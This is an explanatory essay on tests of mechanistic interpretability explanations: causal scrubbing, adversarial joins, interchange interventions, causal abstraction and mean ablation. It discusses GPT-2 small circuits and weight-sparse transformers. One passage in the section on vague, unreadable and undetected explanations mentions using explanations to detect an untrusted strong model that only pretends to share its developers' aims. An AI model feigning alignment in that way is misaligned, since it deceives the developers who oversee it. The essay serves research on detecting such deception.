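Suppose the interference is 0 on half of the inputs, 2 on a quarter and −2 on a quarter, and the neuron's estimate is otherwise exact. The average squared error is 2. It stays at 2 if the whole interference term comes from one random input, but falls to 1 if each half comes from a different random input. With ten equal parts from ten inputs, it would fall to 0.2. The error falls because independent errors partly average out, even though the network is no more accurate.

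By default, the two halves would share a random input because both feed the same sum, so the researcher would also have to send them through separate nodes. Having done so, the researcher could leave out a real mechanism that reduces the squared error by 1. The scrubbed loss would return to 2, the same as the intact network's, and an incomplete hypothesis would recover 100%. (In the parenthesis classifier, separate draws raised one score by seven points, apparently through the same kind of dilution.)

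### Leaving out inhibition

A network may combine a heuristic that usually works with other components that partly counteract it. Suppose a heuristic picks the correct one of two names 90% of the time. On its own, it would give the name it picks a probability of 98.2%, but an inhibitory component lowers this to 90%, which matches the heuristic's accuracy. The table shows the average loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct name).

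| Data | With inhibition | Without inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic right 90% of the time | 0.325 | 0.418 |
| Heuristic always right | 0.105 | 0.018 |

Inhibition helps on the mixed data because it reduces the loss when the heuristic is wrong. If the dataset contains only cases where the heuristic works, inhibition just raises the loss. A hypothesis that leaves inhibition out then lowers the loss, and the heuristic appears to account for more of the network's performance than it does. Redwood Research listed this among the method's limitations and gave an example from GPT-2 small.

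In that model, name mover heads attend to an earlier name and raise its score as the next token. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower their scores. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they hedge against confident mistakes. Across the team's sentences, the model scored the correct name 3.56 higher than the other name on average. The full 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of that difference. A simpler circuit, without the negative heads or the backup heads that take over when name movers fail, came within 0.1.

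The less complete circuit is therefore the better explanation if judged by the average. Wang and colleagues found its gaps by removing further groups of heads from both the circuit and the model, after which the model did much better than the circuit. Comparing the two circuits doesn't isolate the effect of the negative heads, because the simpler circuit also lacks the backup heads. It does show that an average can improve when an explanation loses true parts.

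The team used mean ablation, but resampling should also remove this kind of inhibition. A negative head that runs on a different sentence suppresses a name from that sentence instead of one from the current sentence. Resampling would preserve the inhibition only if the head lowered the favoured answer's score by a similar amount on every input.

Later work has tried to account for negative components, which hurt performance. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses one score that rewards finding components that help performance and another that rewards finding any component with a strong effect, whether it helps or hurts. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), the second score can still penalise a method for correctly finding negative components, because including them makes the circuit perform worse,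 which moves it further from the full model.

Inhibition can hide an omission even when every output is right. In the comments on its appendix, a member of Redwood Research's team gave the example of a model that computes

f(x) = sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x)

A researcher who has found only the first term claims that the other two don't matter. If those two terms share a random input *r*, they contribute sin(r) − sin(r) = 0, and the output is still sin(x) for every *x*. The hypothesis passes even though it misses two of the three components.

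### Comparing losses one example at a time

Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at individual examples instead of an average. A commenter on their post suggested averaging the absolute difference between the intact and scrubbed loss on each example, so that a decrease in loss counts as a mismatch just as an increase does. The XOR hypothesis no longer passes, because its average difference is 0.5. The hypothesis about the sum also fails, with an average difference of 1, as does the hash-guessing hypothesis, with an average difference of 2.875 points.

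The commenter added that the question was controversial even within the causal scrubbing team. Shlegeris replied in the same thread and defended the average with the team's argument about noise. Someone may want to know why a model does well on test data to predict whether it will do well on new data. Reproducing random interference on each example won't help with that prediction, but an explanation that didn't reproduce it would score worse on a per-example test.

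The interference from the earlier example shows how large this penalty can be. The first two rows of the table show false hypotheses. The third correctly treats the interference as noise and samples it as a whole, and the fourth splits it in half.

| Hypothesis | Intact loss | Change in the average loss | Average per-example difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns the second bit | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
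| The last element doesn't matter | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The interference is noise | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The interference is noise, in two halves | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The correct hypothesis has a per-example difference as large as the intact loss, because the errors now fall on different inputs. Per-example comparison also can't distinguish this hypothesis from the version that splits the noise, although the ordinary average can. It therefore fixes cancellation but not lost correlation, and it can't detect the missing terms in the sine example.

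Another commenter rejected the idea that such noise is harmless. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network uses only the sign of some activation. If doubling the activation changes the outputs, the hypothesis is wrong, even if the average loss stays the same. A component that makes no net difference on one dataset may be crucial on another, and a leftover memorised pattern may be harmless now but ruin performance on new data. The commenter wanted to compare the two sets of outputs directly, for instance by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. KL divergence is never negative, so differences on separate examples can't cancel.

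A reader of Redwood Research's appendix gave a similar example, a model that computes sin(x) on data where the correct answer is always 0. A scrubbed model that computed cos(x) would have the same average squared error, though its outputs would be very different. A team member replied that this is the right result for explaining why the model does as badly as it does. A researcher who wants to explain why it produces a sine wave should measure the distance from a sine wave. The reader answered that in a real network nobody would know in advance that the function was a sine. That is a good reason to also compare the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's, which doesn't require knowing the function.

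In GPT-2 small, many per-example mismatches are not noise. Zhang and colleagues searched for attention heads that would make the circuit reproduce the model's errors if added back. They added 63 combinations of head and position to the 26-head circuit and tested the result on new sentences. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Circuits with random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

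Many of these errors depended on the object in the sentence, but the original explanation does not mention objects. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads read from the object, such as "bone", with the corresponding information for "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

An earlier study, *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), pointed in the same direction. It used resampling to compare the outputs of the same circuit and the full model on a million pairs of sentences. The KL divergence averaged 5.15 but reached 14.64, and the worst cases often involved romantic objects such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspected that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in such sentences.

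Their results also partly support Shlegeris. They tested a circuit for completing spans of years, where the second year has to be later than the first. Even in the ten cases where the circuit's output diverged most from the model's, both had the same most likely answer. The divergence was high because the real sentence had a late year, such as 94, which leaves few possible answers, while the replacement had an early one, such as 01, which allows nearly all of them. So a large difference in outputs doesn't always mean the explanation has missed something important.

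Percentages for single examples can also mislead. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) finds that some examples look badly explained only because the model's effect on them is tiny. If the model favours one name by 0.01 and the circuit favours it by 0.11, the circuit is off by 1,000%. The same difference of 0.1 would be an error of about 3% on a sentence where the model favoured a name by 3.56. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting absolute differences.

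The average and the per-example difference measure different things, and reporting both takes little extra work. If the average hardly moves while individual losses change a lot, the swaps have an effect that the hypothesis didn't predict. Further experiments, like the one in which Zhang and colleagues restored heads, can then show whether this effect is noise.

### Explanations as defeasible arguments

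Ignoring a correlation can raise a hypothesis's score as well as lower it, as the hash-guessing game, the split noise and the missing inhibition all show, so one omission can make up for another. Redwood Research had considered whether causal scrubbing could check explanations the way a proof checker such as Lean checks mathematics. This might have worked if omissions could only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

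The team concluded that explanations of networks are defeasible, meaning that a good argument for one can still lose to a later argument. A valid mathematical proof, by contrast, rules out any valid proof of the opposite. The team's view drew on the Alignment Research Center's work on "heuristic explanations". The researchers guessed that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, and that the problem was probably NP-hard, which would mean that no known method could solve it quickly in all cases.

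On this view, a false hypothesis passes because it leaves out a detail, and adding that detail should change the result. In the hash-guessing game, the hypothesis omits that the model treats easy and hard games differently. If replacements must also match on the type of game, hard games can no longer receive guesses from easy ones, and the average falls from 2.625 points to the true 0.25. In the interference example, if both halves of the interference must come from the same input, the squared error rises from 1 back to 2.

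The sine example shows how one argument can refute another. The hypothesis that names only the first term predicts perfect performance. Adding just the inhibitory term makes the first two terms cancel, so the output becomes sin(r), which doesn't depend on *x*. Adding the remaining term restores sin(x). The first and last hypotheses have the same score, but only the last still holds when the inhibitory term is included.

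This defence doesn't work against cancellation if the test reports only the average. If someone adds to the XOR hypothesis that the first bit matters too, every draw returns the original input, but the loss is still 0.5. Similarly, in the sum example, requiring agreement on the last element leaves the loss at 2. In both cases, the added detail is true and restores the correct output on every input, but the average stays the same. Redwood Research hoped that an adversary could supply the missing details, but this would help only where they change the measured number.

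## Would letting an adversary choose the swaps help?

Redwood Research's main proposed remedy, which it credited largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is to have a second party attack the hypothesis. This adversary adds details to the hypothesis, and the researcher reruns the test. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters. The team thought an adversary would probably solve the problem of false hypotheses that pass. The remedy catches most of the examples so far, but it has a blind spot, and the team couldn't define the remedy for every pair of hypotheses.

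### Joining two hypotheses

The adversary's additions form a hypothesis of their own, so the scheme needs a way to combine two hypotheses into one that preserves everything either of them preserves. The team called this operation a join and defined it in two equivalent ways:

- In terms of swaps, the join permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it.
- In terms of graphs, the researcher gives both interpretations the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary. Each node of the combined graph then carries the pair of values that the two originals assign to it.

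Suppose a researcher claims that the toy network, treated as a single node, carries only whether x1 or x2 exceeds 3. The adversary adds that it also carries whether x1 is even. The combined node then has the value (yes, even) on (8, 0, 4). The triple (9, 2, 5) can no longer replace (8, 0, 4) because 9 is odd, and the number of eligible triples falls from 840 to 420.

A join can only remove swaps. In the extreme case, the adversary adds the claim that everything matters, which leaves no swaps and returns the loss to that of the intact network. An adversary can therefore always move a score of 72% to 100%, so only a hypothesis that already scores close to 100% can survive. The adversary's main task is to find out whether such a score is high because the swaps are harmless or because their effects offset each other.

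### Removing false gains

If an adversary demands joint draws in the parenthesis study, experiments 3c and 3d turn back into 3a, and their scores return to 77%. The team draws unimportant activations separately by default partly so that either side can request joint draws. Such a request can only tie draws together, so it can't separate draws that the hypothesis has already tied.

In the hash-guessing game, the adversary adds the game's mode to each node's value, making pairs such as (1, hard). The join then prevents swaps between easy and hard games, which removes the false gain.

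### One strong prediction among many

Shlegeris later regretted that the team had presented causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses rather than as a way to compute one strong prediction. The prediction is that making all the permitted swaps at once, at random, will leave the average unchanged.

But a hypothesis implies that any selection of its permitted swaps should be harmless. Shlegeris asked why researchers should check only the fullest set and not the set that makes the hypothesis look worst. As far as Shlegeris could tell, choosing the worst set was the same as letting an adversary pick a second hypothesis and testing the join of the two.

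Another participant in the discussion pointed out a harsher test that no join can reproduce. The tester chooses which member of an equivalence class to use instead of drawing one at random, and may even replace every input in the class with the same member.

The examples from the previous section show how much these tests differ. In the last column of the table, the tester picks the most damaging permitted replacement for each reference input, then averages the losses.

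| Hypothesis | Intact loss | Random swaps | Worst join | Worst swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model returns the second bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The last element doesn't matter | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The interference is noise | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The interference is noise, in two halves | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The model in the first row returns the first bit. Adding this fact to the hypothesis leaves the average loss at 0.5, but an adversary can add just part of it, that the node carries the first bit only when the second bit is 1. This blocks the swaps between 01 and 11, which had been correcting the model's mistakes, and leaves the harmful swaps between 00 and 10. The average loss rises to 0.75, which exposes the cancellation.

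No join helps with the second row. The model's total is always 2 too high, so after a swap the error is 2 plus the replacement's last element minus the original's. If an input ending in 1 may replace one ending in −1, the reverse is also allowed. Over many runs, the replacements therefore end in 1 exactly as often as the originals do, and the average error stays at 2 however the adversary divides the inputs. A tester who can choose each replacement can raise the average to 3 by always picking one that ends in 1.

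The same freedom is a drawback in the third row, where the hypothesis is right because the interference is noise. No join changes the interference's average effect. But the worst swap always brings in the largest interference available and doubles the loss, so the true hypothesis looks as bad as the version in the fourth row, which gains from splitting the noise. Joins handle both rows correctly.

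One of the researchers behind the first two examples thought that using the maximum loss would avoid cancellation, but expected it to vary less smoothly than an average and to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is. The table supports both points. Worst joins suit someone who wants to explain an average, but they should be reported alongside per-example differences, which detect the case in the second row that worst joins miss.

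### Rewrites that don't fit together

The join assumes that both hypotheses are about the same graph, or that someone can splice their graphs together. This can fail because either side may rewrite the network. For example, the researcher might write a network that computes *n*² − 1 as a node that squares *n*, followed by a subtraction, and make a claim about what the square carries. The adversary might write it as (*n* − 1)(*n* + 1) and make a claim about the factor *n* + 1. The two graphs give the same outputs, but the factor has no counterpart in the researcher's graph, so it is undefined whether both hypotheses permit a given swap.

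The team called this the main failure of its scheme and "a pretty bad problem", because its own experiments relied heavily on rewrites. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it. Forbidding rewrites would make every join well defined but would also rule out many of the hypotheses the team wanted to test.

### Vague, unreadable and undetected explanations

An adversary also doesn't penalize vague hypotheses. The hypothesis that everything matters permits no swaps, so no adversary can refute it. The scheme needs a separate way to reward specific explanations. The team tentatively suggested an entropy budget, though it said it hadn't thought much about the question. For the toy network treated as one node, a budget of 5 bits would exclude "everything matters" and admit "only the 'or' matters".

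Each successful attack forces the researcher to add detail, so explanations that survive may be impossible for people to read. The team had no good ideas for fixing this, which it considered a general difficulty with explaining very capable models. It hoped that some uses would not require anyone to read the explanation. For example, a program might look for explanations of why a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong one take similar actions, and use the explanations' structure to tell whether the strong model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

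The team doubted that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation, and an example shows why. Suppose a network checks whether its input satisfies a long list of logical constraints, and a researcher claims that it always answers "no". The claim is false if even one input satisfies all the constraints, and deciding whether such an input exists is a standard NP-hard problem. An adversary faces a similar search. There are 115,975 ways to divide a class of ten inputs into smaller classes, and each is a possible join. A damaging addition may still exist even if the adversary finds none.

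When the adversary does find one, the new score isn't necessarily closer to the truth. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes ARC's search for a procedure that takes a set of arguments and returns a best guess, treating quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. Causal scrubbing similarly draws activations separately unless the hypothesis links them.

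Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, among the numbers up to *N*. A number of that size is prime with probability about 1/ln *N*, so if *x* and *x* + 2 being prime were independent events, there would be about *N*/(ln *N*)² pairs. But if *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime and therefore doubles the estimate. All the known corrections together raise the original estimate by only about 30%, because accounting for divisibility by larger primes lowers it. A single valid argument therefore moves the estimate from about a quarter too low to about half too high.

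An adversary can also change a scrubbed loss by adding one true detail to the hypothesis. A large change shows that the original hypothesis was incomplete, but the researcher should be able to reply with further details before anyone relies on the new number. Even this may not be enough, because Christiano and colleagues warn that estimates can be systematically inaccurate when someone selects the arguments adversarially, and that having two debaters compete doesn't solve the problem.

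### Adversaries in later work

No published test appears to have let an adversary choose the swaps in causal scrubbing. Redwood Research stopped doing interpretability research a few months after its posts on the method, and most explanations have yet to pass even the version with random swaps. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports circuits that fall short of that standard and expresses hope that later work will reach "full causal scrubbing and beyond".

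Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso searched for the worst swaps by testing a million pairs of inputs for each of three circuits. One circuit was supposed to explain how a small model names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. The KL divergence between its outputs and the model's averaged 3.91 but reached 12.07. In seven of the ten worst cases, the replacement came from the same input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the real prompt didn't contain it. This is a useful clue that something outside the circuit also carries parameter names.

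The largest value in a sample depends on the number of pairs tested, so they also reported high percentiles. For 99% of the pairs, the divergence was at most 8.03. They calculated that about 1,050 independent samples are enough to put an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence.

A researcher can also look for failures without switching to a worst-case claim. Asiaee lets the sampler favour interventions that look likely to fail, then gives those results less weight. Suppose that 1% of permitted swaps do harm, and that the sampler draws from the harmful swaps half of the time and from all permitted swaps the other half. Harmful swaps then make up 50.5% of the sample, but each has a weight of only about 0.02, so their weighted share is still 1%. Effects can still cancel out in the weighted average, but the researcher has about 50 times as many failures to study, and an adversary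 could use them to decide what to add.

The most thorough use of an adversary so far is in a method that removes parts of a network's weights instead of swapping activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple pieces, about 10,000 of which are in use. At each position in a text, a second network predicts which pieces matter, 205 on average. Any combination of the others should be removable, wholly or partly.

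Their reason for insisting on "any combination" also applies to causal scrubbing. Removing two pieces that cancel each other can be harmless even when removing just one is not, and in that case both pieces matter. A method that checked only the removal of all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once could even accept a lookup table with one made-up piece for each training input.

Nobody can test every combination, so the training uses both random ones and ones that an optimiser selects to do as much damage as possible. The result held up well against random removals, which raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. It was much less robust to the optimiser:

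| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the intact model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

An adversarial score therefore depends on how hard the adversary searches, which the researcher also has to choose and report. Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could be much more robust, but they don't want complete robustness. A strong enough adversary can combine the random interference from many unused pieces until it changes the output, and the test would then reject explanations that most people would accept, as happens with noise under the worst swap in the earlier table. They don't have a full answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest requiring it for the removals that people are likely to make when they study or edit the model, on the inputs those people care about.

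## Do later tests leave less to choice?

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true, even when an adversary chooses among them. With interchange interventions, a researcher can also test the opposite prediction by making a swap that should change the output and checking that it changes as predicted. These interventions are slightly older than causal scrubbing, and *Causal Abstraction* traces them to work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and 2021.

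### Swaps that should change the answer

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but gives chosen nodes the activations they have on one or more source inputs. The researcher then makes the same replacement in the interpretation graph I and compares the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions on which the outputs agree. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* presents it as a way to go beyond tests of input-output behaviour.

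In the toy network, the base input (1, 2, 7) fails both checks, so the answer is "no". If A takes its activation from (8, 0, 4), A′ and D′ both become "yes" in I, so the network's answer should also change to "yes". Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the two inputs give A′ different values.

The interpretation now has to work as a program, whereas causal scrubbing uses it only to sort inputs. This makes "everything matters" a riskier hypothesis. A′ and B′ each pass on the whole triple, and after a swap at A the two triples differ, so the researcher has to specify what D′ does with them. Suppose D′ just uses the triple from A′. I then gives the answer for the source input, while the network combines the source's first digit with the base's second. For random triples, the accuracy is

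0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 81%

because the answers always agree when the source's first digit exceeds 3, and agree 52% of the time otherwise. The researcher could raise this to 100% by having D′ take x1 from A′ and x2 from B′, but that would be a real claim about what A and B contribute.

High accuracy is still easy to get with a graph that has few nodes. If I has a single node that computes the "or", a swap at that node gives both graphs the source's answer, so the accuracy is 100% whatever happens inside the network. Accuracy also needs a baseline, as loss recovered does. An interpretation that always answers "yes" would agree with the toy network after 84% of swaps at A, more than the 81% above.

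The researcher also decides how many nodes to swap at once, and early versions of the method allowed only one. Suppose a network has five identical components that each check whether a digit lies between 3 and 6, and it takes a majority vote. A false interpretation claims that two components check only whether the digit is at least 3, two check only whether it is at most 6, and one checks both, with "yes" requiring at least four passes. No single swap can change the answer of either the network or the interpretation, so the false interpretation scores 100% accuracy.

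Making two swaps at once reveals the mistake. With a base digit of 5, the researcher replaces the first two copies' activations with their activations on the digit 1. In I, only three checks now pass and the answer is "no", but three of the network's five copies still vote "yes". Causal scrubbing also catches the error, since the scrubbed network gives the wrong answer for 21% of digits in the range. Current versions of interchange interventions allow several swaps at once.

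### Checking the values in between

Both of these tests look only at the output. Locally consistent abstractions check every step instead. The researcher, usually with an optimiser, learns a translation from each node's activations to the values of its counterpart in I, for example from A's activations to "yes" and "no". The test then compares two ways of reaching a node's translated value:

- compute the node in the network and translate the result;
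- translate the values of its parents and compute the node in I.

An explanation passes if some set of translations makes the two agree at every node. The researcher is not allowed to choose the translation for the output, because translating every output to the same value would let any explanation pass.

The table applies the three tests to three faulty explanations. The first is "everything matters", with D′ using the triple from A′. The second is the correct explanation plus a false claim that C checks whether x3 is prime, when C's activation is constant. The third is for another network, which outputs the average of two identical checks on x1 (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). This explanation includes only one of the checks.

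| Explanation | Causal scrubbing: loss recovered | Interchange interventions: accuracy | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters | 100% | 81% | Fails at A |
| C checks for primes | 100% | 100% | Fails at C |
| Only one of two copies | 75% | 52% | Passes |

"Everything matters" fails the local test because, if A has only two activations, a translation can recover at most two of the 1,000 triples. The prime check fails because a constant has only one translation, which is right at most 60% of the time.

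In the last row, the two output-based tests can make the copies disagree. Causal scrubbing gives the unmentioned copy a random input, and an interchange intervention leaves it on the base input while the other copy changes. (The 75% is based on squared error, with shuffled labels as the baseline.) The local test passes because both copies receive the same input and agree. If the researcher took the copies' activations from separate inputs, they would disagree 48% of the time and the explanation would fail. The local test's result therefore depends on the choice between shared and separate draws, which also mattered greatly in the parenthesis study.

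Whether this explanation should pass depends on its purpose. Knowing about one copy is enough to predict the network's output on ordinary inputs, but removing the check from the network requires knowing about both.

Small errors also affect the tests differently. Suppose a computation has 24 steps, each of which doubles the existing error, and the interpretation adds a new error of one ten-millionth at every step. The local test adds up only the 24 new errors. By the last step, however, the accumulated error is about 1.7, so an interchange intervention that compares outputs will show a large mismatch.

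None of the three tests is strictly harder than the others. Only causal scrubbing lets errors on different inputs cancel. But it also gives each path its own copy of the input, so it can mix more inputs than ordinary interchange interventions and expose failures they miss. A researcher could require an explanation to pass all three tests, which would reject more false explanations but also some incomplete ones that are good enough for the researcher's purpose.

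### Where the theory puts causal scrubbing

The theory of causal abstraction, which *Causal Abstraction* sets out in full, gives these tests a common standard. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result into I's terms, or translate the intervention and carry it out in I. If I is a correct abstraction, both methods give the same result for every intervention the theory covers. Interchange intervention accuracy checks this for the output alone, and local consistency checks it one step at a time.

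The paper works through a task whose input is two pairs of shapes. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs. Swapping one intermediate result requires a base input and a source input, which gives 81², or 6,561, combinations. Swapping both requires a base and two sources, which gives 81³, or 531,441. A network built by hand to follow the algorithm responded as predicted to every intervention.

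Looking at a trained network's weights did not reveal whether it followed the algorithm. An optimiser first had to find a rotation of the hidden layer under which the algorithm fitted. The rotation is another choice, but it is much more restricted than the flexible maps that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* warns about.

The theory classifies causal scrubbing as an ablation method. Because researchers never intervene on I during scrubbing, the theory represents the test with a separate model that has only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch indicating whether anyone has intervened. The claim under test is that the switch does not affect the output. This model omits the nodes A′, B′ and D′.

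For explanations that are only approximately right, the theory leaves three things open: which interventions to sample, how to measure the difference between two results, and how to summarise the differences. In one of the paper's examples, the network adds two whole numbers, while the interpretation rounds each down to a multiple of ten before adding. If the network's sum is then rounded down too, the results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits. The average error is therefore 4.5 and the maximum is 10, and the theory allows either as the score.

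### Why OpenAI used mean ablation

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* shows how an OpenAI team that accepted causal scrubbing as a standard tested its own explanations in practice. The researchers trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, usually 0.15, with the rest of the model fixed at its average activation. The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has only 12 nodes and nine connections.

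The paper divides the standard of causal scrubbing into two requirements:

1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, they should be interchangeable.
2. If it treats a node as irrelevant, any value the node takes on the training data should be an acceptable replacement.

For the first requirement, the team replaced each node in a circuit with a switch between two fixed values and measured the loss. This worked for some tasks but not consistently. A failure does not always mean the explanation is wrong. For example, one node in a bracket-counting circuit has three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list, and two values cannot represent all three. The switch is also a gentler test than the requirement, because it replaces all activations that share a meaning with one constant instead of swapping them with one another.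 This amounts to a kind of mean ablation inside the circuit.

Mean ablation is also weaker than the second requirement, since it tries only one replacement value. In early experiments, the team found the second requirement alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. It argued, however, that the loss of rigour was "not so bad", and answered the three objections that Redwood Research had raised:

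- Mean ablation can put the network in an unnatural state, but this matters only if the circuit depends on the supposedly irrelevant nodes, and it should then hurt performance much more often than help.
- Unpredictable effects on performance should make circuits look worse on average, so they are unlikely to make a model seem more interpretable than it is.
- Removing variation could hide a mechanism that the network depends on. To reduce this risk, the team also removed the circuit and kept the rest of the network, and performance fell severely.

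The first two answers concern averages and may not hold for the team's circuits, because the search algorithm compares many circuits and favours those with a low loss for their size. If fixing some nodes at their means happens to help a few circuits, the search is likely to find them. The team also adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's final scores, because the pruned models were often badly calibrated, and said it was unclear whether this was principled in general. Redwood Research's team had suggested a similar correction for its parenthesis classifier.

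The reverse test doesn't rule out a substitute mechanism either. In the earlier dropout example, where M3 takes over when M2 is at its mean, a circuit of M1 and M3 would do well under mean ablation, and removing both would badly damage the network. The circuit would pass both tests even though it includes M3 instead of M2, which the network normally uses. The paper acknowledges that its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

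The team had a better argument against activation patching between matched prompts. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable contains a set or a string, and both prompts in each pair use the same variable name. Patching between them leaves the name intact, so a circuit can pass the test even if it lacks the part that copies the name to the end of the text. The argument doesn't apply to causal scrubbing, which could draw a replacement from a prompt with a different name.

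Some of the paper's best evidence comes from testing a prediction on the full model, without ablation. If the bracket-counting circuit averages its signal over the whole text, a very long list should weaken the signal and cause the model to treat the list as if it weren't nested. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary dense models of similar capability. Shlegeris had proposed judging explanations by whether they help people find failures like this one.

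### Who has used causal scrubbing

The OpenAI team still thought some variant of causal scrubbing would be necessary for full confidence in its circuits. Few teams have tried to meet that standard. When Shlegeris wrote that few people had built on the method, someone replied that researchers had used it on small models. Both statements can be true, since the parenthesis classifier, the two-layer language model and the hand-built graphs of Scheurer and colleagues were all small.

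Compute is one obstacle, because it can grow exponentially with the size of I, whereas the compute for a single interchange intervention or local check grows only in proportion to the size of the graphs. Another, suggested by OpenAI's early results, is that an explanation that passes with mean ablation may fail with resampling. There is also no agreed test that everyone has to use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the field's standards as still evolving and proposes its own five-dimension evaluation framework.

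### What a certificate leaves open

Under two proposals from 2026, researchers would still use different tests but would report the results more carefully. Asiaee requires a researcher to state where the inputs come from, how the interventions are sampled and what score is averaged. The resulting margin of error applies only to the average defined by those choices.

One experiment shows how much these choices matter. Asiaee took a network that recognises handwritten digits, reduced one layer from 512 units to 256, and measured how often the reduced and original networks agreed after matching swaps. The table shows the estimated agreement when each remaining unit has a 0.1 or 0.5 probability of being swapped.

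| How the network was reduced | 0.1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merge units | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Remove units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |

At the lower probability, the first method needed only 64 runs to certify agreement of at least 90%. At the higher probability, none of the reduced networks reached 90%. Agreement also depended on the score. In a further comparison at 0.5, it was 67.4% when Asiaee counted matching predictions and 57.8% with a score based on KL divergence, a difference too large to be sampling error. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several ways of sampling interventions, from mild to severe.

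A precise score may also do little to separate rival explanations. For the sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small, restoring a three-head circuit recovered 96.4% of the model's behaviour, and restoring a 13-head circuit recovered 97.2%. Both circuits passed a 90% threshold within 110 runs.

Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations on the same inputs and interventions, which makes small differences easier to detect. This works for interchange interventions, where the two explanations can make different predictions about the same swap. But in causal scrubbing, the score comes only from the network, so two hypotheses tested with the same swaps would always get the same score. The hypotheses differ only in which swaps they permit, so their scores are averages over different sets of interventions. More runs make each average more precise, but they don't make the two tests equally hard.

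Asiaee is explicit that the method doesn't address whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, focus on that gap. They ask researchers to disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions under which a measured effect supports a causal claim, as economists commonly do. A paper that uses causal language would have to:

1. state in the abstract whether its claim is causal;
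2. name the strategy that supports the claim;
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each;
4. test each core assumption, show how the conclusions would change without it, or say what finding would count against it;
5. discuss what would follow if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of the ten interpretability papers they examined. In eight of the ten, the researchers relied wholly or partly on a validation score, such as faithfulness, in place of stated assumptions. A second audit reported no such section in 30 papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. The two coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions.

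A common objection to such rules is that researchers will fill the new section with boilerplate. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should distinguish real assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones. In the parenthesis study, for example, treating the equal-count check's 88% score as support for that feature requires a real assumption, that no similar feature describes the two heads better. A researcher who had to write this down would have had a reason to look for strings on which similar features disagree, such as `)(()`, and those strings revealed the mistake.
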